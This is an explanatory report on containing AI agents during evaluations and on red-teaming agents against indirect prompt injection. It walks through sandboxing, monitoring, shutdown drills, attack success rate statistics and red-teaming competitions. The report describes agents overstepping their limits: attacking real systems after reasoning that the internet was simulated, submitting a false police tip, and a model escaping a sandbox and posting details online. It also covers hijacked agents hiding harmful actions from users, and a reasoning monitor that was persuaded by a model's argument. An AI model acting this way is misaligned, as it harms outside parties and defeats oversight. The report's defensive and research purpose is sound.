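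Anthropic has revised its explanation of the incidents. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the agents repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September, it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from their own statements. It now considers the models' behaviour reckless and their reasoning biased towards conclusions that let them continue. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

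Under either explanation, testers need containment that works even when the agent misjudges its situation. The prompt probably also made a misjudgment more likely, because an agent told it has no internet access has some reason to think that any website it reaches is part of the exercise.

### Ordinary tasks on live websites

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed further cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four categories: running commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind an access control or a fee, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The tasks that Anthropic describes in detail had nothing to do with hacking.

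In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned about it only when Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days later. In a separate case, a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them.

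The Philadelphia test had an obvious design fault. A program picked pages at random and the agent was allowed to carry out any task it invented, so nobody had checked that submitting a form would be harmless. A rule against submitting forms, enforced by the harness, would have prevented the false tip, but the testers would then have needed copies of the forms to measure how well the model completes them.

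Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them far less severe than the cyber incidents. It still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures. These cases are a more relevant warning for the company behind the phone assistant, because its agent will routinely fill in forms but never have to break into a network.

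### What the tests had in common

The most basic fault was relying on one layer of defence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on the configuration of the environment. Suppose a tester accidentally leaves a connection open in 1 test out of 50. If a check before the run catches 90% of these mistakes, 1 test in 500 goes ahead with an open connection. If a live monitor then stops 90% of the agents that try to use it, an agent gets through in at most 1 test in 5,000.

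This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which they often don't. A "no internet" line in the prompt looks like a second layer, but if its author and the network's builder share a mistaken belief, both layers fail together. A network check also needs to cover every machine the agent might use. In the July incidents, the misconfiguration affected machines that Claude accessed during the exercise, so a check of the starting machine alone could have missed it.

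Several tasks were also impossible or appeared to be. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the agents could not reach the fictional target or had trouble doing so. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its permitted scope. An agent that keeps trying after the intended routes fail will consider unintended ones. AISI cautions that this only partly explains the behavior, since some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

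AISI hadn't told its agents not to contact real people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The prompts in Anthropic's seven runs set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag. People in hacking exercises usually know not to attack unrelated companies, but the incidents show that testers can't assume an agent will apply the same unwritten rule.

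Finally, most of the monitoring happened after the agents had acted. AISI discovered its incident through general security monitoring, three days after the first action. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it found the January incident in August. By July 30, it had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so testers can't expect the people affected to alert them.

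Live monitoring is difficult in a cyber test because the agent is supposed to attack things. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would raise about 100 false alarms for every real incident. Incidents this rare still matter because Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. At the same rate, 3,000 simulations would have a 26% chance of including at least one incident.

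### Sealing a test, step by step

Three sets of recommendations now cover most of what testers should do. On August 31, Anthropic published rules for partners that run cyber evaluations of its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and it says it follows them itself. AISI described its own changes on October 1 in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) on November 12. All three focus on cyber testing or other high-risk work, so none was written for a test like the one that produced the false police tip, but the steps are still useful for any agent that can change something outside itself.

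Planning starts with threat modelling, which means working out how the agent could misuse each tool, permission and connection. The phone assistant's e-mail tool, for example, could e-mail a real provider, and its payment tool could move real money if somebody left a live bank login in the test account. The builders can go through the tool list they made when building the sandbox and ask what the worst possible call to each tool would do.

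The next step is to block the internet by default. Anthropic's rules allow only one outside connection, to the service that runs the model. AISI has also stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber ranges, and staff must now justify each decision to grant it. When an evaluation of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

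The key to the model service should stay outside the sandbox. A program outside can add it to each request, so the agent never has a copy that it could use elsewhere. Any other passwords should give the agent as little access as possible and expire soon, for example after ten minutes, to limit the damage if they leak. Testers should also be able to cancel them quickly.

Before every evaluation, the testers check that the agent's environment is cut off from outside systems. They can run a script that tries to reach outside addresses from every machine and tool the agent might use, and confirm that every attempt fails. Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

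That second sandbox matters because a containment test can itself become an incident if there is no further barrier behind the one being tested. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* reports that, in an earlier test, Anthropic told a version of Mythos Preview to try to escape. The model got out, e-mailed the researcher in charge and then, without being asked, posted details of what it had done on public websites.

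A sandbox should also limit what the agent can learn about the people and organisation running it. In April, AISI reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was. An agent could misuse such information if it later escapes, so builders should remove staff names, internal addresses and old logs from the sandbox.

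Testers then confirm that the agent can solve the task by the intended route. The reference script described earlier does this for the phone assistant, but it should run shortly before each batch, since a copied site may have stopped working. If a target fails during a run, the harness should end the run rather than leave the agent looking for alternatives. Invented names also need rechecking because, as Irregular points out, people constantly register new web addresses, so a name that was free last month may belong to a real company today. Addresses ending in ".test" avoid this problem because internet standards reserve them for testing, though an agent may recognise them as artificial.

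The prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed and where the network boundary lies. Anthropic recommends phrasing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the agent can reach the internet after all, the claim is false and may confuse it, while the instruction still applies. The January incident suggests that the agent should also have a working way to stop and report a problem. The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards, so the network controls are still necessary.

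During the run, a monitor needs a description of the exercise's scope and must watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. Anthropic's monitor can block an action before the harness carries it out, end the task and alert a person. Watching only the reasoning is risky. When Anthropic applied a newer monitor of written reasoning to the July incidents, it missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's argument that its environment was simulated. A sealed network makes monitoring much easier, since any attempt to connect to an unapproved outside address is a reason to stop the run.

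The last preparation is to rehearse the shutdown. The Australian guidance recommends testing emergency procedures and making sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. A rehearsal should measure how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the run, end all parallel copies and cancel the passwords. It should also take place at night or over a weekend, when a long run may be unattended.

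How quickly staff respond determines which harms they can prevent. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This could leave an agent running for an hour. Mythos 5's package was available for about that long, and 15 systems ran it. Human review is therefore too slow to prevent irreversible actions, so the harness has to block them automatically.

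If an agent reaches somebody outside, the testers should preserve the transcript, find everyone affected and help them repair the damage. AISI worked with the developer platform GitHub to remove what the agent left behind and notify the users it had contacted. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance how organisations will share transcripts and other evidence. The phone company could put these terms in its contract with an outside tester, including how soon each must inform the other.

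Kervin (2026) reported on December 4, in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, that new Canadian federal recommendations describe how organisations can restrict agents' access and limit the damage when something goes wrong.

### When the agent's work is on the web

Isolation makes a test less realistic, and experts disagree about how much realism to give up. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it can underestimate them. Cybersecurity experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) thought frontier models might need a fully cordoned-off environment, since OpenAI's models had got past ordinary network restrictions. OpenAI has moved towards isolation. In October, it described offline environments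 with several layers of defence in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training.

In tests of dangerous abilities, isolating the model makes a failure harder to interpret than a success. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range without internet access, and access would hardly have made that finding less worrying. But if a model fails offline, the testers don't know whether it would have succeeded with the tools and information available online. They can start with a sealed test and consider granting access only if the model fails and finding out whether it could succeed online is important enough to justify the risk.

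In tests of safe behaviour, by contrast, a good result in isolation is weaker evidence than a bad one. If the phone assistant cancels too early in a sealed copy, the company has found a fault it should fix. But even an assistant that makes no such mistake in 3,000 sealed switches might still make one on a live site with a confusing new layout, so some testing on live pages is worthwhile before release.

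An open internet connection gives a test realistic pages but can also make it less valid. An agent that can search the web may find the answer to its task instead of working it out. One run can also leave material online that affects the next, as happened at AISI.

Clear instructions about scope can make a test safer but less realistic. Anthropic thinks some of the cases it disclosed in October might not have happened if the tasks had specified targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. But it also notes that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day. A customer who asks for a cheaper contract, for example, won't tell the assistant to stay off police websites. If every test prompt lists what is forbidden, testers learn little about how the agent handles an ordinary vague request. Testers can use vague prompts only in sealed copies, where the network enforces the boundary, and explicit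 prompts wherever the agent can reach something real.

Isolation and monitoring also take time and money. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and in August many other tasks were still waiting for more secure environments. AISI took about two months to complete the first phase of its security work and resume most of its testing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the model computation it covers. At that rate, monitoring 3,000 phone switches that cost $1,200 in model usage would add only $240, so delay is likely to be the larger burden. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours for a complete evaluation, which leaves little time for the lengthy escape testing that Anthropic recommends.

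An open test saves the company the cost of building a sandbox, but the test's mistakes mainly affect other people. Suppose the phone company runs 3,000 switches on live websites and the assistant submits something it shouldn't in 0.5% of them. Fifteen providers or customers then have to deal with a false order or cancellation. They never agreed to take part, and they may not know why it happened.

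Between a sealed copy and the open web, the company has several options:

| Arrangement | What it can test | Main cost | Remaining risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed copies of websites | Complete switches, including orders and payments | Weeks of building, and pages that become outdated | Very low while the seal holds |
| Approved live sites, with submissions blocked | Searching and comparing current offers | Maintaining the list and the block | Extra traffic, and pages that change something when opened |
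| Test accounts with providers that have agreed | Orders and cancellations on the providers' own software | Negotiating with each provider | Mistakes that leave the test accounts |
| Live sites, with a person approving each submission | Nearly the whole task | Staff time and slower runs | Harmful submissions that the person overlooks |
| Open web, with a review afterwards | The whole task under real conditions | Little beforehand | Any action that the agent takes |

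Human approval is practical only for small tests. If each switch involves five submissions and a person needs one minute to check each, checking 100 switches would take a little over eight hours, and checking 3,000 would take 250. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests may also stop reading them carefully.

A reasonable plan for the phone assistant would use sealed copies for the 3,000 switches, because testing the claim about early cancellations takes many runs and involves actions that customers can't undo. The company could then run a few hundred searches on approved live sites, with submissions blocked, to see whether current pages cause new errors. It could study the remaining questions about real orders with 100 supervised switches through test accounts at two or three providers. Before each stage, someone outside the team that built the test should check the network, the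 passwords and the shutdown procedure.

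## Red-teaming an agent that reads, remembers and acts

People who attack a chatbot usually type to it directly and try to make it write something it should refuse. A tester can judge such an attack by reading the reply. An agent also reads material that strangers wrote, so somebody who never talks to it can still send it instructions. Because it has tools, it may then do something harmful, such as making a payment or cancelling a contract. The user is then the victim, and may notice nothing if the agent's final message looks normal.

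*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, traces this weakness to an old problem in computer security. The harness generally combines the developer's trusted instructions with e-mails, files and web pages in a single input, without clearly separating them. Researchers often call an attack through such material an indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from a direct one, in which the user types the hostile message.

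### Where hostile text can enter

| Route | Who could plant the text | In the phone-contract case | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Anyone who can publish or edit part of it | A seller's offer page | The same page with and without the text |
| E-mail | Anyone who knows the address | A message that imitates the old provider | Genuine messages alongside it |
| Tool reply | The tool's supplier, or anyone who can add to its data | A customer review in the search results | Hostile text only in fields that an outsider can fill in |
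| Stored memory | Whoever wrote what the agent saved earlier | A note from last year's switch | At least two sessions, with clean inputs in the later one |
| Another agent | Whoever controls or has hijacked that agent | The old provider's negotiating agent | A counterpart that passes on hostile text |

Attacks through memory take the most effort to test. If the assistant saves a hostile note in March and acts on it in June, a test of the March session alone will show no harm. Testers have to save a snapshot after the first session, start a second session from it, and compare the result with a session whose memory never held the note.

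### Planning the attack

A red team's threat model describes who the adversary is, what they want, what they can see and which text they can change. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave their attackers control of one piece of text in one source, such as an e-mail. The attackers could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom know. But they had only one turn and could not respond to what the agent did. The researchers therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

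The forbidden outcomes should be actions or states that a program can check, such as a payment to an account outside an approved list. Reading only the agent's last message is not enough, because a successful attack can be mistaken for a successful defence. On DTap, the red-teaming platform with copies of PayPal and Slack, Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused the request in words.

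The planner also has to decide whether an attack counts when the user can see that something went wrong. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it in its final message. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, but both took it and hid it in only 8.5%. For an irreversible payment, the higher figure matters more, because a customer who learns about it afterwards has still lost the money.

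Human attackers are better at inventing new attacks, while automated ones can make thousands of attempts and repeat the same campaign on the agent's next version. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained because it considered existing red-teaming methods a bottleneck. A small company could have people look for new kinds of attack and then use a program to vary them and measure how often they work.

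Testers should report the attackers' full budget of attempts, working time, money and information about the agent, because a failed attack means little if the attackers had only an afternoon. Some testers instead measure how much a successful attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards reliably. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be beaten for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Those tests concerned help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but cost is also a useful measure for fraud. If a dishonest seller earns £50 from each hijacked switch, an attack that costs £2,000 to develop breaks even after 40 customers.

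During the campaign, testers should record every attempt, including failures, with the exact text, the agent's version and the final state, and they should group near-copies. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data and still found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company that counted these as 63 separate flaws would greatly overestimate how many kinds of attack it had covered.

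After a repair, the attackers need a new budget and access to the repaired version, because rerunning the old attacks only shows whether those attacks still work.

### A planted instruction in an offer page

In the phone-contract case, the adversary is a seller that controls the text of its page on the comparison site. The seller can use the assistant as any customer would, to see how it responds, but can't read the assistant's prompt or anyone's e-mail. The seller wants the assistant to order an expensive contract that breaks the customer's conditions, or to send the cancellation fee to the seller's account. The sandbox's database records either outcome.

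The testers write 60 simulated customers and give the attackers 30 of them to practise on, with five days and 2,000 runs. The attackers then hand over their ten best texts. The testers run each text three times for each of the other 30 customers, which makes 900 runs. They also run these customers three times each with an honest page, because the assistant may choose the wrong contract without any attack. Suppose they get these results:

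| What the testers count | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes in all runs with a planted text | 27 of 900 (3%) |
| Successes with the strongest text | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Customers harmed in at least one run | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Same outcomes with the honest page | 2 of 90 (2%) |

A seller who has found the strongest text will use it every time, so publishing the 3% would understate the risk. The company should plan for 20%, though about two percentage points of that would probably have happened anyway.

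It then adds a filter that removes suspicious text from pages before the assistant reads them, and the ten old texts now fail in all 900 runs. After another five days, the attackers find a text that the filter misses and that works in 7 of 90 runs, or about 8%. The filter has more than halved the success rate of the attackers' best text, but it would have seemed to solve the problem if the testers had tried only the old texts. The testers should also repeat some ordinary switches, since the filter could delete genuine terms and conditions and make the assistant worse at comparing contracts.

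A limit in the harness would protect the customer's money more reliably. If the harness allows payments only to accounts on a list that the assistant cannot edit, the assistant cannot send the fee anywhere else, whatever text the page contains. But the seller could still try to sell an unsuitable contract. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences of this kind, which restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. Chen and colleagues likewise found that protective instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection.

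### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. These two measures can give very different impressions of the same model. Dziemian and colleagues report that attackers succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13 models they tested, but those successes covered 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

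The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in that study could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission, because people mostly submitted attacks that seemed to have worked.

The attack success rate also grows when an attacker can try repeatedly, just as an agent's pass@k on ordinary tasks grows with k. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

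Real attempts are not independent, and the success rate often grows more slowly with repeated tries than it would if they were. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. If the tries were independent, the rate would reach 38% within ten tries and 99% within 100. A model in which the attacker has a 7.5% chance per try on 63% of the targets and no chance on the rest comes much closer, giving 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures would fit too, but only if the targets differ a lot in difficulty. Testers should therefore publish the success rate at several numbers of tries, along with the results for each scenario, so that readers can see where repeated attacks eventually succeed.

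CAISI found the same pattern when it tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the tries had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, two would have been enough to exceed 80%. The average is also a poor measure of risk because it gives equal weight to tasks that differ greatly in harm. The agent was often tricked into downloading and running a malicious program, which could open the way to many other attacks. A more elaborate task, stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom, succeeded less often but would do far more damage than sending an unwanted e-mail.

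Each time a customer's assistant opens a hostile web page, the attacker gets another try without doing any more work. If 10,000 assistants read the page and 1% obey it, the seller hijacks about 100 switches by writing one page.

Developers differ in how much of this they publish. VentureBeat compared the disclosures for three models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave separate rates for each surface (a setting in which an attack can reach the agent), ranging from 0% to 78.6%. It also gave rates for 1 to 200 attempts, with safeguards on and off. OpenAI published only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google published only relative improvements for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since published separate rates for direct and indirect attacks on GPT-5.6.

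### Why a list of known attacks flatters a defence

A fixed list of attacks takes few resources to run and tests every model the same way. But developers can train on a published list and adjust their filters until the listed attacks fail. The result then shows only how well the defence handles known attacks. A real attacker studies the defence first and keeps only the attacks that get through it.

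Averaging success rates across attacks can hide a strong one. Suppose a list holds 100 attacks, of which 99 work 1% of the time and one works 60% of the time. The average success rate is 1.6%, but an attacker who finds the strong attack will succeed in 60% of attempts.

In experiments published in January 2025, CAISI measured the gap between existing attacks and attacks designed for a particular model. It used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters hostile text while doing a legitimate task. The model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK's AISI developed new attacks against it using a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11%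 for the strongest existing one.

The results on the held-back tasks show that the team had not merely tuned its attacks to a few tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces: travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The experiments tested one model that is now old, so the 81% is not evidence about current ones, but the reason for the gap still applies. Dziemian and colleagues point to later work in which adaptive attackers, who adjust to the defence they face, easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

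Automated attackers can become a fixed test too. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to test its models and to make them more robust. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, which come through tools and outside content, the average success rate against Sol was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. The gap may exist partly because agents are harder to protect than chats and partly because Sol had learned to resist GPT-Red. Testing Sol with an attacker that had no part in its training would help to separate these explanations.

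### The public competitions

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition sponsored by the UK's AISI and several AI companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to violate their policies. The agents worked with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. An automated judge assessed each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts. They caused more than 62,000 policy violations and got every model to commit every type of forbidden behaviour.

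Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The difference was largest when the goal was a forbidden action (36.8% against 4.2%). A company that tests its agent only by typing hostile messages to it will therefore miss the kind of attack that succeeds more often. The competition's overall success rate of 12.7% is also per session. The rate per attempt was 3.4%, or 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts.

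The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. Most models violated their policies in nearly all scenarios within ten tries. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and related models tended to share weaknesses.

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported on the next contest, which was smaller, with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. It covered only indirect attacks, and attackers usually had to make the agent hide what it had done. They again succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that called tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

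The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on other models, while none of those that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Testers looking for attacks that work on many models should therefore start with the strongest model they can get. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten, so a single success doesn't show how often an attack will work.

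CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that red-teaming contests show how well defences hold up against people who keep looking for new attacks. CAISI helped with the analysis and receives data for its own tests. CAISI also reports that, in a separate evaluation, DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading US models, for example into sending phishing e-mails or running malware.

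In more recent results, attackers' success rates still vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a contest from November 16 to 27, 2026, with 24 models. Attackers broke GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%, almost 40 times as often. The scenarios and attackers differ from those of earlier contests, so these figures can't show whether models in general have become safer.

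### Automated attacks on a whole workplace

DTap, released in May 2026, uses an attacking agent with more than 200 strategies instead of a crowd. Chen and colleagues gave this agent a malicious goal and a target. The attacker chose what text to plant and put it in one or more of the prompt, the environment (such as an inbox), a tool or a skill, which is a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. After each attempt, it used the result of the platform's final-state check to improve the next one. People then reviewed the attacks for quality and practicality.

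The resulting benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks, covering both malicious users and outsiders, as well as harmless tasks that test whether a defended agent can still do its work. The agents built with Google's ADK did worst against outsiders, with an attack success rate of 55.7%. OpenClaw running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst against malicious users, at 59.6%. Attacks on Claude Code, the most robust agent, still succeeded just over 25% of the time.

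Planted instructions worked more often in tools and skills than in the environment, which suggests that agents are more likely to follow text from their own tools than text from a web page. A company that installs a ready-made skill from the internet should test it as carefully as an incoming e-mail. Agents were easier to hijack through e-mail and calendars than in financial software, where they often ignored obvious planted instructions. The phone assistant's inbox may therefore need more testing than its bank connection.

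The attacker developed DTap's final attacks against a stand-in agent, so every other agent is tested on a fixed list of attacks. The list is strong and recent, but an attacker who adapted to each agent would probably do better.

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the attack change in response to each target. The platform, released in August, has more than 10,000 scenarios, and a typical one takes 97 tool calls, compared with 15 in DTap. Each scenario consists of a harmless task, a working environment and a hidden set of safety rules. Before accepting a scenario, the builders check that its grader passes a safe outcome and flags an unsafe one. In a human audit, 99.3% of the sampled graders were correct.

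An OpenART attack runs in rounds:

1. The attacker looks at the parts of the environment it may see and proposes changes, for example to a file, a tool, the agent's plan or its long-term memory.
2. A program outside the target rejects any change that the rules do not allow.
3. The target agent attempts the same harmless task in the changed environment.
4. The grader scores the result, and the attacker uses the score to choose the next changes.

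The task and the safety rules stay the same throughout, so a higher success rate in later rounds comes from better attacks. The attacker plans its changes as paths through a graph in which one change can make another possible. This matters in long tasks, where a series of individually harmless steps can add up to a violation.

Across 75 combinations of 15 agents and five models, the attacks succeeded 85.0% of the time. In simple scenarios, attacks that changed the whole environment were only 1.8–2.7% more successful than those that changed the instructions alone, but in the most complex scenarios the advantage was 17.2–17.6%. Short tests therefore miss much of what an attacker can do to an agent with a long job. After the researchers accounted for the model and for how well the agent did its ordinary work, the choice of agent explained a further 7.6% of the variation in attack success. This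 is another reason to test the harness and the model together.

The 85% looks far worse than the rates from the competitions, but the tests counted different things:

| Test | Attack success rate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, January 2025 | 81% | The strongest tailored attack on one model |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 12.7% | User sessions, direct and indirect attacks together |
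| Dziemian and colleagues | 0.5–8.5% | Single human attempts, usually including concealment |
| Chen and colleagues, DTap | 55.7% for the worst agent | Attacks by outsiders, developed on another agent |
| *OpenART Arena* | 85.0% | A search that tries to get the best result over several rounds |

An attacker who succeeds in 17% of rounds has an 85% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent rounds. OpenART's rounds are not independent, because the attacker learns from each one, but the calculation shows why ranking these tests by their headline success rates would be misleading.

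### Permission, secrecy and scarce experts

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the legality of an attack depends heavily on whether the tester had authority to access the system. In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a system's owner may still sue the tester or close their account. The company behind the phone assistant can authorise attacks on its own harness, but not on the comparison site or the bank. It should also check whether the model provider's terms allow hostile testing.

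Planting the hostile page on the live comparison site would also expose other people to the attack, since any customer's assistant that opened the page would read the same text. The testers should use their own copy of the site. If they need to test a provider's real software, they should get written permission that specifies the systems, accounts, dates and allowed goals, a contact who can stop the test, and who may publish the results.

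Simulated environments carry some risk, because a hijacked agent may try to leave the sandbox. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan has its environments attacked before a contest to see whether an agent could escape, and monitors agents while they run. Participants must supervise the agents they use, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent loses the right to compete.

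If a test does affect people outside it, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends working with the affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance is voluntary, and its definition of an incident excludes actions an adversary told the agent to take. A payment a red-teamer tricked an agent into making would therefore not count as an incident, though the person who lost the money needs to be told just as much. The company can cover such cases by writing the same duties into its contract with the testers.

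Testers who find a successful attack must also decide whom to tell and what to publish. In ordinary software, they usually tell the owner privately and publish after a repair or an agreed deadline. This is harder with agents, because one attack may work on several developers' models and the repair may require new training. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full data to the UK and US institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model.

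This was a responsible choice, but it limits what outsiders can learn. A buyer who tries those 95 attacks on one of the closed models from the contest should expect almost none to succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that rarely work on those models. The buyer could either ask the researchers to run the full benchmark or write new attacks with the public testing software.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models, because attacking agents takes more technical work than attacking chatbots did. The best performer in the company's early contests was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. Gray Swan now offers training and beginners' challenges, and in October 2026 it opened a contest in indirect prompt injection with $300,000 in prizes. It also runs private tests of models without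 their safeguards, for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements. The agreements keep dangerous attacks from spreading, but they also stop this small group of experts from sharing what they learn.

Results also go out of date quickly. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A buyer who relied on the older result would have greatly overestimated how many of these attacks worked on the new model, and would have learned nothing about attacks that worked only on the new model. The company should therefore repeat the attacks at each release and give attackers time to find new ones.

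### When the attackers fail

If the red team makes 2,000 attempts to redirect a payment and none succeeds, the formula for clean runs would put the success rate below about 0.15%. That limit applies only to more attempts of the same kind by the same team, so an outsider with a better method could succeed more often.

The results of red-teaming can depend heavily on who takes part. In the 2026 competition, four of the 464 participants produced four of the five families of attack that worked most widely. A team of five drawn at random from the participants would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of those four. Companies improve their odds by choosing red-teamers for skill, but they can't know in advance who will have the idea that works.

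Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does, according to a 2025 article by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The article is based on a workshop with experts from academia, government and companies. CSET argues that people often take a promise to red-team a system as an assurance that it will be safe, when the results only show how the system behaved at one time under particular conditions. It adds that the choice of testers and scenarios reflects the company's own predictions about what could go wrong.

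A failed campaign can still be good evidence if the testers show that their attackers could have succeeded. CSET suggests including a version of the model without safeguards whenever the aim is to test those safeguards. If the attackers redirect the payment in 70 of 200 attempts with the phone assistant's safeguards off and in none of 200 with them on, the safeguards are probably helping. If the attackers succeed only once with the safeguards off, the attacks were too weak to test the safeguards.

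CSET also proposes measuring how many characters or words attackers have to change in a prompt to get past different versions of a model's safeguards. That seems less useful for agents, where moving the same text from a web page to a tool's description may matter more than rewriting it. Measuring the attacker's cost would capture both kinds of change.

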